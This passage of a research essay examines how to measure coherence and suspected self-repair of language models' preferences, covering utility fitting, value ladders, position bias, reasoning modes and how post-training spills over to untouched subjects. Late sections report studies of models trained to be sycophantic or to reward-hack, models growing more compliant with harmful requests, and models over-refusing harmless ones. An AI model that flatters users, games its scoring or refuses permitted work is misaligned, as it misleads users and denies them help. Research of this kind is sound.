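In *Utility Engineering* (2025), Mazeika, Yin and colleagues applied this procedure to 23 models and 500 outcomes, ranging from receiving a kayak to a 10% fall in global poverty. The 500 outcomes make nearly 125,000 pairs, so the researchers sampled about 9,000, focusing on pairs for which the fitted utilities did not yet predict a clear preference. They asked for each preference ten times in each order, and tested the fitted utilities on randomly chosen pairs that they had left out of the fitting.

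More capable models were more coherent by every measure. Mazeika and colleagues used scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, to measure scale. These scores had a correlation of 0.76 with the accuracy of the fitted utilities on held-out pairs and −0.79 with the logarithm of the cycle rate. For GPT-4o, the fitted utilities predicted 92.0% of held-out choices, compared with 50.3% for a simulated model that answered at random.

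Mazeika and colleagues state that cycles fall below 1% in the largest models. But for GPT-4o, one of the most capable models they tested, they report a base-10 logarithm of −1.61, or a cycle rate of about 2.5%. Their random model has a rate of about 33%, while coin flips should give 25%, so they probably didn't count cycles in the simple way. Cycle rates from two experiments are comparable only if the researchers counted cycles the same way in both.

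They also tested whether the utilities stay the same under changes that should not matter. They translated the questions into six other languages, added typing errors, reworded the questions, changed the option labels, and put the questions after long stretches of software engineering text. The utilities of GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini stayed highly correlated across all these changes. This helps in detecting real change, because rewording the questions between March and June should not by itself produce a new ranking.

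The order of the options still mattered in some comparisons. Asked to choose between $3,000 and a car, GPT-4o picked whichever came first. At $10,000 it took the money in both orders, and at $1,000 it took the car in both. Mazeika and colleagues conclude that a model forced to choose expresses indifference by picking based on position. Averaging the two orders, which turns such a pair into a 50–50 split, improved the fit across many models. On this reading, the March assistant may have been nearly indifferent between A and C. It would still be incoherent, given its other two preferences, but "prefers C to A" would overstate its preference.

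A good fit does not show where the coherence came from. The models were already post-trained chat models. Mazeika and colleagues also found that the utilities of more capable models resemble each other, which they suspect is due to overlapping pretraining data. That explanation would favour inheritance from pretraining over self-repair, but they did not test it.

### Value ladders

A utility function can fit a fixed set of choices and still fail to predict the next one. Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, therefore varied the options. Suppose the assistant prefers charity A to charity B. If A then finds a better treatment for the same disease and nothing else changes, the assistant should still prefer A to B. If it switches to B, and also prefers the improved A to the old one, its preferences form a cycle that choices among the original charities would not have revealed.

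Ajayi and colleagues took statements from the set that Mazeika and colleagues had used and turned each into a ladder of seven tiers. The original statement sits at tier 4, with three worse versions below and three better ones above. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the ladders, and people checked them and picked out 35 for revision. GPT-5.5 then judged whether each ladder was in a clear order, and 100 of the 146 ladders survived. The test set every tier against 30 fixed comparison statements, with 20 forced choices for each pair, half in each order. Each ladder and comparison statement gives a curve of seven win rates, and the curve passes if

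p₁ ≤ p₂ ≤ … ≤ p₇

A model's strict monotonicity score is the share of its 3,000 curves that pass. The average across 16 configurations (some models appear twice, with reasoning on and off) was 59.5%, and the highest was 80.1%, for Opus 4.6 with reasoning. When choosing between two tiers of the same ladder, however, the models picked the higher tier 97.3% of the time on average. They could tell which tier was better, but often failed to apply that ranking when the alternative came from outside the ladder.

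Larger models did not consistently score higher. Without reasoning, the smallest GPT-5.4 model, Nano, scored 25.3%, the mid-sized Mini 54.1% and the standard model 41.3%. Llama 3.1 8B, a much weaker model, scored 60.0%. Ajayi and colleagues conjecture that distillation, in which developers train a small model to imitate a larger one, may make the small model more coherent than the larger one.

The strict score is open to two errors. The first is that it passes flat curves. If a model rejects all seven tiers of a kayak ladder in favour of saving a life, its win rates are all zero, so they never fall and the ladder passes. A model that ignored the tiers and always chose the comparison statement would score 100%. This matters for Opus 4.6, whose average curves were notably flat. A separate statistical test found a reliable upward trend in only 58.0% of its curves with reasoning on, the lowest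 figure of any configuration. Some of its leading score may therefore reflect firm choices that stayed the same whatever the tier.

The score can also be too harsh. A curve that dips from 0.80 to 0.75 fails, even though the model prefers the ladder statement at both tiers and has no cycle. Chance or order effects can cause a small dip. But Ajayi and colleagues report that most win rates were close to 0 or 1, which suggests that slight dips near the middle don't explain all the failures. They also found that tier position helped predict held-out choices on about 95% of ladders, so the models respond to the tiers, but their preferences don't keep the tiers in order.

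Failures were more common on some subjects than others. With reasoning off, they averaged 38% on personal freedom, 40% on religion, and 68% on life and species. Ajayi and colleagues suggest that models reproduce disagreements in their training data. This is plausible, but one or two unusual ladders could produce the whole difference, since after the checks the religion category contained one ladder, personal freedom three, and life and species four.

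### Why the results on scale differ

Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026), in *AI Revealed Preferences*, found that coherence rises with capability. They tested 20 models from ten providers and required each model to act on its choices. In one experiment, the model chose between two questions, drawn mostly from Quora, and answered the one it preferred. In another, it chose between tasks from GDPval, a collection of professional tasks from 44 occupations, and began work on the one it picked. On the Quora questions, the correlation between capability and the logarithm of the cycle rate was −0.67.

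The disagreement with Ajayi and colleagues may come partly from the measures. Wang and colleagues counted cycles among different questions, while the ladder test looks for any dip among versions of the same statement, so a model can have few cycles and many dips. The range of models also differs. Mazeika and colleagues, like Wang and colleagues, included several weak models, which can produce a steep trend even if coherence levels off among strong ones. Most configurations in the ladder test were recent and fairly capable.

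Position bias could also produce a trend. Wang and colleagues put the options in random order and counted cycles from the raw choices. With this method, a model that always picks the first option would look very incoherent, because the winner of each pair would be random and about 25% of triples would form cycles. If they had asked in both orders and averaged, the same model would look indifferent, because every pair would be a tie and there would be no strict cycles.

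Some of the weaker models came close to this. Llama 3.3 70B favoured whichever GDPval task was listed first by odds of about 257 to 1, after adjusting for its preferences between the tasks. When Wang and colleagues excluded every model with a strong position bias, the Quora correlation weakened to −0.60 but remained statistically significant, while the equivalent rank correlation was no longer significant. The GDPval correlation weakened to −0.25 (p = 0.42). They prefer the unfiltered results because a preference that changes with the order of the options is incoherent whatever causes it.

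That position is fair for measuring a model's overall coherence, but less suitable for detecting repair. Suppose an update made the assistant less inclined to pick the first option. Its cycle rate would fall, and this could be mistaken for the assistant revising its preferences, though it had revised nothing. Experimenters should report position bias and order-corrected cycles separately, so that a change in one is not mistaken for a change in the other.

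Reasoning is also confounded with capability. The six weakest models in Wang and colleagues' set answered without reasoning first, while the six strongest either always reasoned or could choose to. On the Quora questions, models that reasoned had an average position bias of 94 Elo points, compared with 230 for those that did not. (On the Elo scale, which is used to rate chess players, a gap of 400 points means odds of ten to one.) So reasoning may partly explain the trend with capability. The direct way to settle the disagreement would be to run both measures on the same models with reasoning held fixed, which neither group did. For now, there is fairly good evidence that cycles become rarer from weak models to strong ones, but not that coherence keeps rising among strong models.

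### Transitive choices that depend on the format

Preferences can be free of cycles and still change with how the experimenter presents the options. Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, gave 12 models a choice between investment portfolios, each described by its expected return and its standard deviation, a measure of risk. The models had to answer with a single token. For models with public weights, they read the scores the model assigned to each label before sampling. This removes sampling noise, but the order of the options can still affect the scores.

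To correct for order, they presented every menu twice with the labels swapped. If Δu is the score of the first option minus the score of the second, the corrected gap is

Δz = ½ (Δu − Δu_mirror)

Subtracting one term from the other cancels any fixed bonus for coming first, because the bonus is the same in both, and leaves the real preference, which changes sign when the options swap places.

After this correction, the models were highly transitive. Buchanan and Foster took sets of three portfolios in which a model chose A over B and B over C, and checked whether it also chose A over C. Eleven of the 12 models did so at least 95.7% of the time, and Claude 4.5 Haiku did so 85.7% of the time. Choosing at random would give 50%. All 12 models always preferred a portfolio with both a higher return and lower risk.

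The models did much worse on two invariance tests. In one, Buchanan and Foster offered a model the same portfolio under both labels. An unbiased model would give each label the same probability and score 1. GPT-4o scored 0.009 and Claude 4.6 Sonnet scored 0.000, so they put nearly all the probability on one label. This fits the view that models pick by position when they are indifferent, and the choice doesn't affect the outcome because the portfolios are identical.

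The other test is harder to excuse. Buchanan and Foster added a third portfolio that was plainly worse than both of the others. It should have left the odds between the original two unchanged, a requirement that economists call independence of irrelevant alternatives. If D is the change in the log odds, the score for each comparison is

I = 2 / (1 + exp|D|)

The averages ranged from 0.920 for Llama 3.1 8B to 0.122 for Gemma 4. In a single comparison, a score of 0.122 means the useless option changed the odds by a factor of about 15. Such shifts can reverse a weak preference but usually not a strong one. The answers to a March question with two charities and a June question with three could therefore differ without any repair.

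High transitivity may also be easy to achieve in this setting. Buchanan and Foster summarise the choices with

V = μ − β(σ² + μ²)

where μ is the expected return, σ the standard deviation and β the model's aversion to risk. The formula explained between 89% and 98% of the variation in the score gaps of the open-weight models. A model could therefore produce a consistent order by fresh computation, working out something like V each time it sees a portfolio. Choices between outcomes that have no common scale, such as a kayak and a tax law, are a harder test.

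We can learn little from these results about what pretraining alone produces. Buchanan and Foster call some of their models "base models", but the versions they tested include Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and others that developers had already tuned to follow instructions.

### When measured preferences do not guide conduct

Questionnaires show whether a model's choices agree with each other, but not whether the preferences behind them affect anything else the model does. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) tested this by offering models outcomes they had said they liked. They first fitted utilities for seven models in four subject areas, including countries and political policies. These utilities predicted an average of 94.4% of held-out choices, so by the usual standard the preferences were coherent.

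Each model then wrote essays, summaries of grant proposals, reports on technical incidents, and translations from Chinese. The prompt described a competition and promised that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the model's work won. Zhou and Ackerman chose an outcome from the top third of that model's own ranking for one version of the prompt and from the bottom third for the other. A panel of three AI judges compared the results without seeing the promises.

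The work done for a preferred outcome won 51.2% of the comparisons that were not ties, with a 95% confidence interval of 48.7% to 53.6%, so the preferred outcome made no detectable difference. The models could do better work when the prompt changed in other ways. An explicit appeal for effort won 76.8% of comparisons against the same prompt without it, and calling the model "world-class" at the task instead of "skilled" won 61.2%. Promising a harmful outcome made the work worse, and it won only 40.5% of comparisons against work from a prompt with no promised outcome.

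The models may not have believed in the sponsor, or post-training may have taught them to do equally good work whatever the reward. Either would explain the result without implying that the rankings are meaningless. Even so, if the assistant's charity rankings become consistent in June, that does not show that it will allocate a donation budget any differently.

Wang and colleagues offer a partial answer, since their models had to carry out the task they chose. Many models chose the shorter of two versions of a task more often when the task was tedious, such as sorting words into alphabetical order, than when it was creative, such as writing metaphors. These preferences at least determine which work a model takes on. Zhou and Ackerman measured how well a model does the work, which these preferences don't show.

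A model's advice can also fail to reflect the values it endorses. *Pseudo-Deliberation in Language Models* measured this on 4,941 situations in which someone asks for guidance. For each situation, a model stated whether it would encourage, discourage or be neutral toward each of ten basic values, such as security and tradition. It then gave advice directly and, separately, after writing out four steps of reasoning. Another AI system identified the values in each reply.

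The match between stated values and advice, on a scale where 1 is perfect and random labels score about 0.30, was weak throughout. Here are the results on a common set of 500 situations:

| Model | Direct advice | Advice after written reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.453 | 0.415 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.477 | 0.498 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.477 | 0.432 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.442 | 0.399 |

Reasoning made the match worse in three of four models. With GPT-4o, values such as achievement and power often appeared in the reasoning but not in the advice. Correcting the reasoning before the model gave its advice barely helped, raising the score from 0.432 to 0.444, while correcting the finished advice raised it from 0.451 to 0.577. The scoring is imperfect, because a reply that never mentions a value counts as neutral towards it, and good advice may leave a value out for good reasons. Even so, someone who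 read only the reasoning would have overestimated how closely the advice followed it, so an experimenter looking for self-repair should score the advice itself.

### Turning reasoning on and off

Many recent models have a reasoning mode, in which they write out a line of thought before answering. Developers often let users turn it off. This gives experimenters a convenient comparison, because the weights stay the same and only the computation before the answer changes.

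Ajayi and colleagues tested six models both ways. In the table below, the strict score is the percentage of curves that never fall, and the trend score is the percentage with a statistically reliable rise.

| Model | Strict score, off | Strict score, on | Reliable trend, off | Reliable trend, on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3 | 58.2 | 86.1 | 76.8 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1 | 74.3 | 82.3 | 70.0 |
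| GPT-5.4 | 41.3 | 58.6 | 77.2 | 66.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0 | 80.1 | 63.5 | 58.0 |
| Nemotron-3-Super | 71.9 | 74.0 | 89.6 | 74.3 |
| GLM-4.5 | 79.5 | 70.7 | 79.1 | 75.8 |

Reasoning raised the strict score in five of the six models, by as much as 33 percentage points in Nano. With reasoning on, Nano scored well above the standard model with reasoning off. Reasoning lowered GLM-4.5's score by nearly nine points.

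The share of curves with a reliable trend fell in all six. Flatter curves would produce this combination of effects, since they pass the strict test but show no trend. So reasoning may have made the models more decisive about which statement they preferred, as well as better at keeping the tiers in order. Counting the flat curves separately would show how much each change contributed. The prompts also differed, since the reasoning version told the model to take its time and reason through the question. A cleaner design would run each wording with the reasoning mode on and off.

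If the gain holds up under these controls, the same weights can give more coherent answers when the model does more computation within one context, which is evidence for fresh computation.

The ladder test result is not evidence of self-repair. Each question contained only one pair of statements, so the model never had two of its own conflicting answers to compare. It also couldn't carry anything over to the next question, because its weights were frozen and the test gave it no memory.

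An experimenter can check for lasting effects by measuring coherence with reasoning off, then on, then off again. If the weights and memory have not changed, the last measurement should match the first, apart from chance. If a coherence gain remains when reasoning is off again, either it was stored somewhere or the developer changed the model in the meantime. Even if the charity circle comes back, the assistant might still make a lasting repair if it saw the contradiction and had somewhere to record its decision.

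### Separating random variation from incoherence

The "hot mess" view of AI failure uses the word "incoherence" differently. It concerns how much of a model's error is random variation between attempts, as opposed to a mistake the model makes every time. For a numerical answer y to a question whose correct answer is t, the average squared error divides into two parts:

E[(y − t)²] = (E[y] − t)² + Var(y)

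The first term is the consistent error and the second is the random variation. In the hot mess sense, a model is incoherent when random variation makes up a large share of the total error.

Random variation in an assistant's answers is different from incoherence in its preferences. An assistant that gives the same circular ranking of charities in every conversation has no random variation, but its preferences are incoherent. Another assistant might have a stable order of A, B and C but depart from it at random in one answer out of ten, so its preferences are coherent on average even though its answers are noisy. If reasoning or a new checkpoint reduces that noise, fewer cycles will appear by chance, and the experimenter may wrongly credit the assistant with repairing preferences that were already coherent.

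### A minimum battery for before and after

No single score avoids all of these errors. To trust a measured difference in an assistant before and after a suspected repair, an experimenter needs at least roughly the following set of measures.

| Measurement | How to run it | False result it guards against |
|---|---|---|
| Forced choices | The same options before and after, in both orders, at least ten answers per order, each in a fresh conversation | A preference that depends on order or on one lucky answer |
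| Identical options | Offer the same option under both labels | A fall in position bias that looks like a revised preference |
| Useless third option | Add an option that is clearly worse than the other two | A reversal caused by a different menu |
| Cycles and fitted utilities | Correct for order, then test the fit on held-out pairs | Choices that avoid cycles only because the model is indifferent |
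| Short ladders | Improve or worsen one feature of an option, and count flat curves separately | A ranking that fits only the original wording |
| Conduct | Have the model carry out its choice, such as dividing a real or simulated budget | A change in answers with no change in behaviour |
| Reasoning mode | Run everything with reasoning off and on, using the same wording | Extra computation that looks like a lasting repair |

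The experimenter should run the whole battery twice on the same checkpoint before doing anything else. The difference between the two runs shows how much the scores move by chance, and a later change has to be clearly larger to count as real. Runs at temperature zero, where a model always picks its most probable token, will usually understate this variation because a repeated question mostly gets the same answer. Varying the wording of the questions gives a better estimate.

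Small changes in cycle rates take much more data to detect than large ones. Telling a rate of 2.5% from a rate of 1% takes about 1,200 independent triples in each run, and more in practice, because triples that share a pair are not independent. An experimenter who already knows of a cycle can learn more by focusing questions on it. For the March assistant, a few hundred answers about A and C will be more informative than thousands about kayaks.

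Keeping the result for every pair, as well as the totals, also helps show whether a particular repair worked. The overall cycle rate could fall from 4% to 2% even though the repair failed and the cycle the assistant flagged in April is still there.

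## Testing coherence on matters no training objective touched

Omohundro's argument implies that a system repairing itself would fix even flaws that nobody was exploiting, so one place to look for self-repair is in subjects that training did not reward. Suppose the charity assistant's developers rewarded it in an April update for ranking restaurants consistently, and its circular preferences over charities disappeared as well. The reward did not target those preferences, so the assistant may have repaired them itself, but the restaurant training may also have spilled over. To judge which happened, an experimenter has to know how far consistency usually spreads beyond the subject that training rewarded.

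### The test in steps

1. Choose the subjects. The model must contradict itself on them reliably at the start, or there will be nothing to repair. At least one untouched subject should be close to what training rewarded, and at least one should be remote from it.
2. Show that no objective rewarded consistency on the untouched subjects. This means searching the training data, the reward rules and the instructions given to any AI judge, after deciding what would count as such a reward.
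3. Measure contradictions on every untouched subject before and after the change, with the same questions and the same controls for order and wording.
4. Take the same measurements on the subject that training did reward. If contradictions didn't fall there, the training failed, and a lack of spillover means nothing.
5. Train a second copy from the same checkpoint on the same examples, without the consistency reward. Any improvement in this copy came from something else.

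A model can also contradict itself less often just because it avoids taking a position. In *Position*, Pres and colleagues warn that pressure to be consistent may lead a model to give overly conservative answers. An assistant that calls all three charities equally worthy never ranks them in a circle, so the experimenter should count ties and refusals separately.

### Why "untouched" is hard to establish

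The developers of the strongest models keep their training data and reward models private, so outsiders can't search them to check whether any objective touched a topic. Developers can run that search, but they could still miss an objective that rewards consistency on a topic, such as charities, without mentioning it.

*Position* shows how common such objectives are. Pres and colleagues write many kinds of consistency as a single rule:

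φ = 1[ R(x₁, …, xₙ) → S(y₁, …, yₙ) ] − 1

R is true when the inputs are related in some way, and S is true when the outputs are related as they should be. The score is −1 if R is true and S is false, and 0 otherwise. With different choices of R and S, or a different φ in the last two rows below, the same framework covers methods that researchers usually treat as separate.

| Aim or method | Related inputs | What consistency requires |
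|---|---|---|
| Less sycophancy | The same question from users with different opinions | The same answer |
| Robustness to wording | A question and its paraphrase | The same answer |
| Factual coherence | Two statements that contradict each other | Opposite verdicts |
| Calibration | A question, and a request to estimate the chance of answering it correctly | An estimate that matches the actual success rate |
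| Feedback from the model itself | A task, and a request to grade the answer | Higher probability for answers with better grades |

Any of the first three could affect how the assistant ranks the charities. Suppose it preferred C to A in March because the user had just praised C. Training it to ignore users' opinions could then remove the circular preference, even though a search of the training data for "charity" would find nothing. Researchers are also training more kinds of consistency. *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* (2026) adds two methods that act on a model's internal processing and applies consistency training to four more kinds of prompt change.

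Reward models cause a similar problem. A reward model is a network that predicts which answers people will prefer, and developers use it to score answers on every subject. If the people who supplied the preferences marked down self-contradictory answers, the reward model may penalise contradictions on subjects those people never saw. But it usually scores one conversation at a time, so training is less likely to have touched contradictions between separate conversations, like the March circle, than contradictions within a single reply.

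With open training data, an experimenter can start from a base model and supply all of the post-training, so that its contents are known. Liu, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations*, did this with Tulu 3, a public collection of examples for supervised fine-tuning. They had another model remove every example relevant to any of the 66 values they planned to study, which left 19,748 examples. As far as the filter worked, the post-training data contain no examples relevant to those values, but the base model's pretraining text still contains plenty about values.

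Invented subjects help limit the influence of pretraining, because no one can have written about or rewarded a ranking of minerals from a planet the experimenter has just made up. But a model may treat an invented mineral as a kind of gemstone and apply preferences it already has. If the descriptions contain too little detail, its choices may be close to random, and any circular preferences will be due to chance. The experimenter can reduce this problem by giving each mineral several features that favor different rankings, and keeping only the circular preferences that recur when the questions are repeated.

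Probability judgements are another candidate. If one statement implies another, a coherent model should give the second at least as much probability as the first, so "the animal is a sparrow" should never be more probable than "the animal is a bird". *From Token Probabilities to Semantic Constraints* (2026) reports that larger models often broke such rules more than smaller ones did. In one condition, the largest Gemma 3 and Qwen3 models beat an uninformed baseline on only 23.8% and 12.6% of examples. These results make it less likely that ordinary training effectively rewards such consistency, although an ineffective reward would produce the same results.

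### How far trained opinions spread

The most detailed evidence on spillover comes from Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*. They used Pew Research Center survey questions on which two groups of Americans had different majority answers. The pairs were Democrats and Republicans, college graduates and people with at most a high school education, and evangelical Protestants and everyone else. For each pair, they split the questions in half, wrote 25 rewordings of each question in one half to use for training, and kept the other half out of training. Each half had 100 questions for party, 78 for education and 52 for religion.

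They then trained three base models on 11 mixtures, in which the first group's answers made up 0%, 10%, and so on up to 100% of the examples. Each model went through five sequences of training, all starting with supervised fine-tuning, and some continuing with preference optimisation, reinforcement learning or both. If n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of questions on which the model gave each group's majority answer, its agreement with the first group is

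Agr = n₁ / (n₁ + n₂)

A score of 0.5 means the model leans neither way. On questions covered in training, the models usually leaned further than their data, so a corpus with 70% Democratic answers tended to produce a model that gave Democratic answers more than 70% of the time. On questions not covered in training, the models leaned in the same direction, but less.

The table below gives the average distance of the agreement score from 0.5, in percentage points, first on covered questions and then on uncovered ones. The number in brackets is the uncovered figure divided by the covered one.

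| Groups | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3 8B | OLMo 2 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Party | 35.5, 18.8 (0.53) | 35.4, 19.2 (0.54) | 35.6, 25.6 (0.72) |
| Education | 37.3, 9.2 (0.25) | 29.5, 9.1 (0.31) | 35.1, 13.6 (0.39) |
| Religion | 36.1, 19.7 (0.55) | 35.4, 20.0 (0.56) | 37.3, 21.2 (0.57) |

Roughly half of the leaning carried over to the uncovered questions for party and religion, and about a third or less for education in most cases, possibly because party and religious opinions come in familiar bundles. A model that has read a lot of political text may learn to answer like a Democrat in general, whereas there may be no such bundle for college graduates. The education figures may also overstate the spread, because a model that picked between the two groups' answers by coin flip would score about 5 points on that many questions.

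The leaning on uncovered questions also levelled off. It followed the mixture while the first group's share was between 30% and 70%, but changed little outside that range. So stronger training on one subject need not produce more spillover. An experimenter can test whether spillover removed the charity circle by training several copies with rewards of different strengths. If it did, the effect should grow with the reward at first and may then level off.

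Liu, Xu and colleagues measured which way a model leans and did not count contradictions. The two are related, because a model that gives Democratic answers to questions outside its training has become more uniform in its opinions. But both halves of the questions came from the same surveys, so even the uncovered ones were close to the training. The base models also picked the first option on at least 94.9% of questions, which left no usable measurement from before training. The comparison is therefore between mixtures, with the balanced mixture as the reference.

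A further experiment makes it harder to establish that training left a preference untouched, even when the training data is open. Liu, Xu and colleagues had pairs of trained models with opposite leanings answer 5,000 questions from each of three ordinary collections, covering common sense, general knowledge and school mathematics. They then trained smaller models on those answers. In every combination they tested, the smaller models' opinions differed in the same direction as those of the models that had written their training data. This happened even with the mathematics answers, where a search for political opinions would have found none. So if another AI system wrote part of a model's training data, the experimenter has to test that system for the preference too.

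### Which subjects count as near

A model may not organise subjects as people do, so it may not place restaurants closer to hotels than to charities. Liu, Bhatia and colleagues tested what predicts spillover between values. They took 66 values from Anthropic's constitution and found enough public preference data to train on 49 of them. They trained four base models on each of those 49 separately, once with preference optimisation and once with supervised fine-tuning, and measured the effect on all 66 in 11,188 scenarios where two values conflicted.

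If a is how often the original model acted on some value, and a′ is how often it did so after training on another value, the transfer is

G = (a′ − a) / (1 − a) when a′ ≥ a, and G = (a′ − a) / a otherwise

A rise from 0.60 to 0.70 gives a G of 0.25, because training closed a quarter of the remaining gap. G can be negative, since training on one value can weaken another.

Similarity between the written descriptions of two values barely predicted the transfer, with a rank correlation of 0.05. Similarity between the model's activations, the numbers inside the network as it processes text, predicted it much better, with a correlation of 0.45 for the best methods. One of these methods takes the difference between the average activations on replies that follow a value and on replies that go against it. This difference gives each value a direction, and values with similar directions count as close.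 A symmetric measure could have reached at most about 0.89, because the effect of value A on value B can differ from the effect of B on A.

So an experimenter should rank subjects by the model's own activations before seeing any results. For the charity assistant, this could mean comparing activations on consistent and inconsistent rankings of restaurants, hotels and charities. A correlation of 0.45 leaves most of the variation unexplained, so two subjects are too few to show that transfer fades with distance, and ten or twenty would be better. Someone without access to a model's activations might use an open model as a rough substitute, because the similarities between values were much the same across the models tested, with an average correlation of 0.84.

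Liu, Bhatia and colleagues also trained 64 versions of one model, each on a different set of six values. When the experimenters inserted a reply that violated those values into the conversation, versions whose values were similar to each other tended to hold to them more reliably (ρ = 0.43). So trained-in values can withstand pressure in a way that looks like conviction, and an assistant that defends its new ranking of charities has not shown that it chose that ranking.

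### Consistency training as a positive control

Consistency training is a useful example of spillover with a known cause, because researchers apply the training pressure themselves. They typically take a plain question and a version with a misleading cue, such as a user who says they like a wrong answer. The model answers the plain question, and researchers then train it to give the same answer when the cue is present.

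*Bias-Augmented Consistency Training Reduces Biased Reasoning in Chain-of-Thought* (2024), which introduced this method, tested nine forms of biased reasoning. Training against one form reduced biased reasoning across the eight left out of training. The effect did generalize, but to fairly similar problems, since resisting one misleading influence is a lot like resisting another.

Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025), in *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, trained models on questions from three collections and tested them on a fourth, MMLU. They compared two versions of the method, one that trains the model to give the same answer whether or not the user suggests a wrong one, and another that trains it to have similar activations in both cases. The table shows the percentage of questions on which each model avoided the wrong answer the user had suggested.

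| Model | Before | Trained on answers | Trained on activations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 48.9 | 61.7 | 64.0 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 70.4 | 80.0 | 82.4 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 62.1 | 74.0 | 73.3 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 67.8 | 79.5 | 80.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 86.0 | 89.2 | 86.7 |

The two versions had similar effects on behaviour but changed the model differently. In Gemma 3 4B, training on answers pushed the activations for the two prompts further apart, while training on activations barely changed the measure that training on answers optimises. If two kinds of training can produce nearly the same consistency through different internal changes, the consistency alone is poor evidence of what produced it.

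Irpan and colleagues also trained models to respond to disguised harmful requests as they did to plain ones. The models refused more of the disguised requests, but some also began refusing harmless requests that only looked harmful. Trained consistency can therefore extend to cases where it is unwanted.

In *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, Africa and Mani (2026) tested seven consistency training methods on 108 models that they had deliberately trained to misbehave. Across 602 runs, the effect depended on the type of misbehavior. Consistency training usually reduced reward hacking, in which a model exploits flaws in how its work is scored, but it reduced sycophancy in only 25% of runs and mostly made it worse. The sycophancy result differs from that of Irpan and colleagues because the models started out differently. Irpan's models mostly answered the plain questions without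 flattery, so training spread good answers, whereas Africa and Mani's models were already sycophantic, so training spread the sycophancy.

One consistency-training experiment included control models trained on their own single most likely answers, with no scoring or selection for consistency. Reward hacking still fell in 70% of these control runs, while sycophancy hardly changed. Much of consistency training's apparent benefit on reward hacking therefore came from training on self-written answers. Without such a control, an experimenter running the untouched-dimension test could mistake this effect for the spread of consistency.

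Africa and Mani also found that models became more compliant with harmful requests, a behavior far from what the training targeted. The average score on a separate compliance test rose from 0.003 to 0.113, and scores rose in 489 of 494 runs. But many kinds of further training weaken refusals, so this may have had little to do with consistency.

Training can determine which of two conflicting commitments changes. The reward in Pres and colleagues' *Self-CTRL* is the same whether the model's behaviour changes to fit its stated rule or the rule changes to fit the behaviour. The result can resemble an agent that noticed a conflict and decided what to give up, although weight updates resolved the conflict.

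In these experiments, consistency spread to new questions, other biases and new categories of request, all of which resemble the training. None of them tested whether a model that had learned to resist users' opinions also had fewer circular preferences, which would be further removed from the training.

### The transfer ratio

A single number makes it easier to compare distances. If t is the rate of contradictions on the trained subject and u the rate on an untouched one, the transfer ratio is

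T = (u_before − u_after) / (t_before − t_after)

A ratio of 1 means contradictions fell as much on the untouched subject as on the trained one, and a ratio of 0 means they didn't fall on the untouched subject at all. In this invented example, the April update rewards consistent rankings of restaurants. Hotels are close to restaurants in the assistant's activations, and charities are far from them.

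| Subject | Before | After, with the reward | After, without the reward | Transfer ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restaurants (trained) | 20.0% | 8.0% | 17.0% | |
| Hotels (near) | 20.0% | 11.0% | 18.0% | 9.0 / 12.0 = 0.75 |
| Charities (remote) | 20.0% | 18.8% | 19.0% | 1.2 / 12.0 = 0.10 |

The control copy, which trained without the reward, also improved slightly. Subtracting its gains leaves 9 points on restaurants, 7 on hotels and 0.2 on charities due to the reward, so the ratios to the restaurant gain become 0.78 for hotels and 0.02 for charities. Almost all of the small improvement on charities would have happened without the reward.

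Small ratios are hard to measure. Suppose each rate comes from 1,000 independent sets of three options. If we treat the 12-point drop as exact, the 95% range for the simple ratio is roughly 0.49 to 1.01 for hotels and −0.19 to 0.39 for charities. The experimenter can say that less consistency carried over to charities than to hotels, but not whether any carried over to charities. Reliably detecting a drop of 1.2 points would take about 17,000 sets for each measurement.

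The ratio also depends on the starting rates. If the assistant had contradicted itself on only 4% of the charity sets, the drop could not have exceeded 4 points, and the ratio could not have exceeded 0.33. When starting rates differ this much, the share of contradictions that disappeared is a better measure.

### Distance and noticed conflicts

There is a mathematical reason to expect gradient pressure to fade with distance. Let L_t be the loss on the trained subject, and let L_u be a loss that measures contradictions on the untouched subject, which training never uses. After one small update on the trained subject, the second loss changes by approximately

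ΔL_u ≈ −η ∇L_u · ∇L_t

The product is large when the weight changes that help with restaurants would also help with charities. It is close to zero when the two subjects depend on the weights in unrelated ways. If the gradients point in opposing directions, training makes the untouched subject worse. Real training consists of many updates, and the gradients change along the way, so the actual result may differ from what the product predicts. The correlation of 0.45 between activation similarity and transfer loosely fits this explanation.

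Self-repair should follow a different pattern, because the assistant has to notice that its preferences conflict and have some reason to resolve them. An assistant dividing a donation budget may be unable to finish while its ranking of charities is circular. A circular ranking of hotels may last indefinitely if the assistant never has to book one, however close hotels are to restaurants. Self-repair should therefore first remove conflicts that the assistant notices and that cause trouble, even on remote subjects, while leaving nearby conflicts that never cause trouble.

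Showing that incoherence harms performance does not separate the explanations, because reinforcement learning also penalises incoherence that spoils a task. A cleaner experiment would use two copies of the March assistant. One would receive the April update but have no conversations about the circles. The other would have frozen weights and a memory. For the second copy, the experimenter would take many known circles, both near and remote, and randomly choose half of each kind. The chosen circles would come up in tasks that require all three rankings at once, while the three rankings in each remaining circle would never appear together in a conversation. The choice is random because an assistant may be better at spotting contradictions on familiar subjects.

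If gradient pressure reduces contradictions, those in the updated copy should decrease most on subjects close to restaurants. If the assistant repairs itself, contradictions in the frozen copy should decrease mainly in the circles that came up in tasks, and distance from restaurants should matter little. No one has published this experiment, and both results could occur, since an assistant can be subject to both processes.

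### Could a trained habit transfer evenly?

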